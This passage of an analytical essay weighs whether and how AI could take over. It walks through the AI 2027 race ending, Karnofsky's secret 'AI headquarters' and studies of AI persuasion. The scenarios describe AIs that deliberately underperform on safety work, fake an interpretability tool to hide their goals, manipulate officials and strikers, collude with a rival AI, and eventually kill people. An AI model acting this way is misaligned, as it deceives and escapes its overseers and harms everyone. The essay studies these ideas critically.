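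People could still refuse to work, and this sometimes succeeds. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new German government. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. Millions stopped work, Berlin lost its electricity and trains, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI would be more vulnerable to a strike at the power stations than the soldiers were.

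But the strikers in 1920 knew who had taken power, and they had unions and a rival government to organise them. A worker who refuses alone usually loses their job and changes nothing. If a power station needs 60 of its 100 staff to run, 41 have to walk out together to stop it. An AI that handled people's messages could see a strike coming and offer the organisers more money, or tell each group that the others had already given in. It might also make itself so useful to hospitals and food shops that a strike would hurt the strikers first.

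The international supply chain gives people another way to resist. An AI that controlled one government would still need Taiwanese processors and Dutch chipmaking machines, and other governments could block the sales. The Netherlands already bars ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Such an embargo could keep the AI from expanding for years, which might give other countries time to catch up. But it wouldn't turn off the chips the AI already had, and governments would have to maintain the embargo while their own companies lost a very rich customer.

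Strikes and embargoes become less effective as robots take over more of the work. People therefore have the most power to stop an AI while it still depends on millions of them, which is also when it has the most reason to behave like a useful employee.

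## The AI 2027 scenario, in which people give AI its power

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which an AI takes over largely by gaining authority the way a useful employee can, without breaking any rules. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is racing against DeepCent, a Chinese rival. People keep control of AI in the "slowdown" ending and lose it in the "race" ending. In the race ending, the AI works for intelligence agencies and large companies, so it never has to outfight them. If that is plausible, premise 1 is wrong, since an AI wouldn't need to match the strongest institutions before it could rule through them.

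### The race ending, step by step

| Date in the story | What happens | What the AI is good at | What people fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to September 2027 | AI takes over OpenBrain's research | Programming, then research | Check work they no longer understand |
| October 2027 | A committee keeps a suspect AI running | Looking harmless in tests | Stop on worrying but inconclusive evidence |
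| November and December 2027 | Its successor advises senior officials | Office politics and good advice | Get advice and safety checks from elsewhere |
| 2028 | AI runs new factories and weapons | Engineering and planning | Keep people in charge of weapons |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs join forces | Bargaining with each other | Notice that a peace treaty serves the AIs |
| 2030 | AI kills nearly everyone | Biological weapons and drones | By now, nothing they do would help |

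The story relies surprisingly little on the number of copies. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 50 times human speed, and its algorithms improve 50 times as fast. Multiplying copies by speed gives the increase in the amount of thinking:

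(300,000 × 50) ÷ (200,000 × 30) = 2.5

Progress becomes 12.5 times faster with only 2.5 times as much thinking, so most of the gain must come from Agent-4 being a better researcher. This fits premise 3, that speed and copies aren't enough by themselves. But it's also an example of Bostrom's indirect reach, because the fast programmers help build something cleverer than they are.

Agent-4 has goals its developers didn't intend, because its training rewarded success more than honesty. OpenBrain's safety researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The researchers want to stop using it, but DeepCent is only two months behind. A joint committee of company and government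 representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. In notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an example of how Agent-5 wins trust. It builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test, but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also gives such good advice that officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do.

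Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect an AI in this position to escape onto other computers, because somebody would probably notice eventually and the AI would lose the trust that was bringing it more power. But they say it might take the risk if it couldn't build a successor that shared its goals, or if it expected its developer to respond weakly. Agent-5 also avoids an open coup in 2027, because people could still cut its power supply and have nuclear weapons, and it loses very little by waiting a few years.

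In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. Human workers follow instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month, a rate of 12 million a year. That is more than 200 times the roughly 54,000 humanoid robots that companies may ship in 2026, although the robots in the story aren't necessarily humanoid.

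AI 2027 defends this growth by noting that countries quickly converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. It also estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. But the comparison leaves out the mines, steel mills and chip plants that supply the car factory, which a robot economy would have to reproduce too. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robot repairs and tacit knowledge also apply here. If he is right, this step could take decades. Agent-5 could survive such a delay because people would still be working for it, but they would have much longer to change their minds.

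The step in 2029 seems harder to believe. DeepCent's AI also has goals of its own, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against people. Their governments then sign a treaty to replace both with a single successor, which the governments think will protect both countries but which actually serves the two AIs. The AIs would have to negotiate this while both governments watched for betrayal, and no experiment has tested anything like it.

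In the story, the AI kills people only once its robots can replace them, so Heninger's point that an early massacre would be suicidal doesn't apply. By then the AI has long since taken over. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control, more than two years before anyone dies.

### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a more secretive route. He thinks AIs that wanted to overpower people would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers, do research and build robots without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent or buy it for them. The AIs might recruit these allies with profitable inventions, threats, or a promise to treat them well after the takeover. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realise what it was. The AIs could also use their employer's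 data centre as a headquarters while faking evidence that they were doing their jobs.

If the headquarters grew strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could gain that strength by allying with one group against another, much as Cortés did in Mexico. But a secret headquarters is vulnerable at the start. It needs chips and electricity, and obtaining them leaves records. One frightened ally could also report it.

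Agent-5 avoids this problem because it operates from OpenBrain's data centre, and later from the government's own economic zones. The army protects these sites, and closing them would shut down the country's main weapons programme. However, this route requires many more people to give their approval in the early stages, and any of them might refuse.

### Fodor's objection and the persuasion experiments

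Both routes depend on AI getting people to do what it wants. James Fodor argued in 2022 that this would be difficult. Leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their personal presence, social skills and victories, and Fodor doubted that an AI could inspire the same loyalty through text or video. A human front man might inspire it, but the AI would then depend on him. Bribes would be risky too, because governments can freeze bank accounts. Like Kruel, Fodor asked where an AI would learn to manipulate people.

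Developers can train a model to persuade, which at least partly answers Fodor's last question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both methods probably matter more than making models larger or tailoring arguments to each person, but they also made the models less accurate.

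AI can now beat skilled people at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to argue for British policies in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. These people included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group discussed a neutral topic.

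| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So in this one skill, speed gave an AI an ability that the best people lacked, contrary to premise 3.

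AI can also influence what people do. In another of the experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

In these experiments, people talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others had an ordinary version,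 and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, Velez and colleagues estimate that the quiet version would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open one by 21. Part of the reason is that 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the quiet version affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was still small:

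0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot could not secretly sway a whole population, at least by mentioning a subject in passing. It is less reassuring about Agent-5, which advises a few officials on the decisions it is trying to influence. The officials bring up the subject themselves and ask for its opinion. On a committee of ten, a shift of 21 percentage points would be about two votes, enough to turn 4–6 into 6–4. Officials would know more and have more at stake than the voters did, so the real shift might be much smaller. But they would also talk to Agent-5 every day, which could make up for any fading of the effect. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, where participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

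Fodor's point about loyalty still seems right. Nobody has shown that an AI can make strangers risk their lives for it, and agreeing with a policy is much easier than joining a coup. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by having the AI work through leaders who already have followers. Soldiers obey the president, and the president listens to Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true while its advice is good and serves the leaders' existing goal of beating China. It would be harder to persuade a president to knowingly give up power.

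### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but they don't think of it as a separate species that will escape human control. They distinguish capability, what an AI can do, from power, what it is in a position to change. An AI that can plan a war better than any general has no power over the army until somebody connects it to the chain of command. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require AI to do well in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones.

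Self-driving cars' ability to drive didn't determine where they were allowed to drive. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

But a good record is weak evidence about an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power. Agent-5 makes sure it has no visible failures like Cruise's. Limiting what an AI can do is safer than relying on its record, because the limits work even if the AI is lying. For example, a power company could let an AI recommend changes to the grid but require an engineer to make them. This works only while the engineer still understands the recommendations and sometimes refuses them.

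Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The debating experiments came close to testing this, but changing your mind about a policy or giving to charity isn't clearly against your interests. The prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, though nobody has refuted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argued that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now say more about how fast AI may improve. They expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their view, institutions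 provide stability but need serious reform. They want society to become better at withstanding AI's harms, so that safety doesn't depend only on giving models the right goals.

They also want people to remove some obstacles that slow AI's benefits. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make testing faster. This is sensible for medicine, but it means many of the obstacles are rules people can change. Agent-5's economic zones grow quickly because governments waive such rules, partly on its advice.

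### The pressure to hand over authority

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that competition will force institutions to give AI more authority than they would like. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the White House justify one risk after another by saying that China is only two or three months behind. A general who insists on human approval might lose to one who doesn't. If 1,000 drones attack over ten minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only 20 shots. The army could let AI fire at drones without approval and still have people choose targets on the ground, but if an enemy let AI do both, the army would be under pressure to do the same.

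The events of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. The Pentagon refused to accept any limits on how it used Claude, as we would expect from the argument from competition. But the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks, even though American companies were competing with China.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, gives another reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research. They also expect slow factories and regulation to delay AI's effects on the economy. If both predictions are right, AI has to improve and spread gradually. But if AI researchers can make up for the shortage with better algorithms, a company could build a superintelligence before the rest of the economy has changed much. Institutions would then have months instead of decades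 to decide how much to trust the superintelligence.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, noted that several companies were now close to the lead and wrote a variant in which OpenBrain's two American rivals are only a month behind. A smaller lead makes pausing riskier, but officials could also ask a rival's AI to check Agent-5's advice. This check would work only if the AIs didn't collude.

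### How the forecasts have moved

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since changed their minds in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The median for a superhuman programmer moves back 1.5 years |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
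| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a later stage, at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

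The larger change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based it mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taking that as a share of the doubling gives:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

A 1.7-fold speedup from AI would be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors in its modelling, and couldn't say for certain why its earlier model had been wrong.

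Paul Christiano has also changed his view. He had doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. Kapoor and colleagues, writing on the same day as Lifland's group, reported that expert reviewers had clearly rejected papers by leading AI agents that tried to do open-ended research. Both findings could be right, since AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments before it can choose good questions, though a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose good questions too.

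The new forecasts make the story's first step look more likely to happen soon. They provide little evidence about the later steps, because we can't infer from a faster research programme how a committee will vote or whether generals will hand over their weapons. If anything, an earlier date gives people less time to prepare for those decisions.

### What a scenario can prove

Sceptics such as Kruel have long complained that nobody explains how a takeover would happen. *AI 2027* answers that complaint by laying out the steps, so readers can say which one they don't believe. It also shows that a takeover story doesn't need nanobots or mind control, though it does need very capable AI. CFG's *The future of AI*, a European study, uses five scenarios to test whether a policy would work in several possible futures. A scenario can be useful for that purpose even if it never happens.

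It can't show that a takeover is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues decided how the committee voted, and they could just as easily have written 4–6, as their other ending demonstrates. Kruel's point that adding a premise never makes the whole more likely applies here too. The first five steps are enough for a takeover. If each has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all five is:

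0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These numbers apply only to this route, and an AI might find another. The scenario is also more favorable to people than it might have been, because Agent-4 is caught, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that a real AI in its position wouldn't be.

Kokotajlo's record gives the scenario some credibility. In 2021 he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But most of his known successes are about technology, and the race ending depends at least as much on how leaders behave under pressure. For evidence about this, AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. Players may take more risks than real officials would, because losing has no real consequences, or fewer, because people who join an exercise about AI takeover already suspect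 that the AI is lying.
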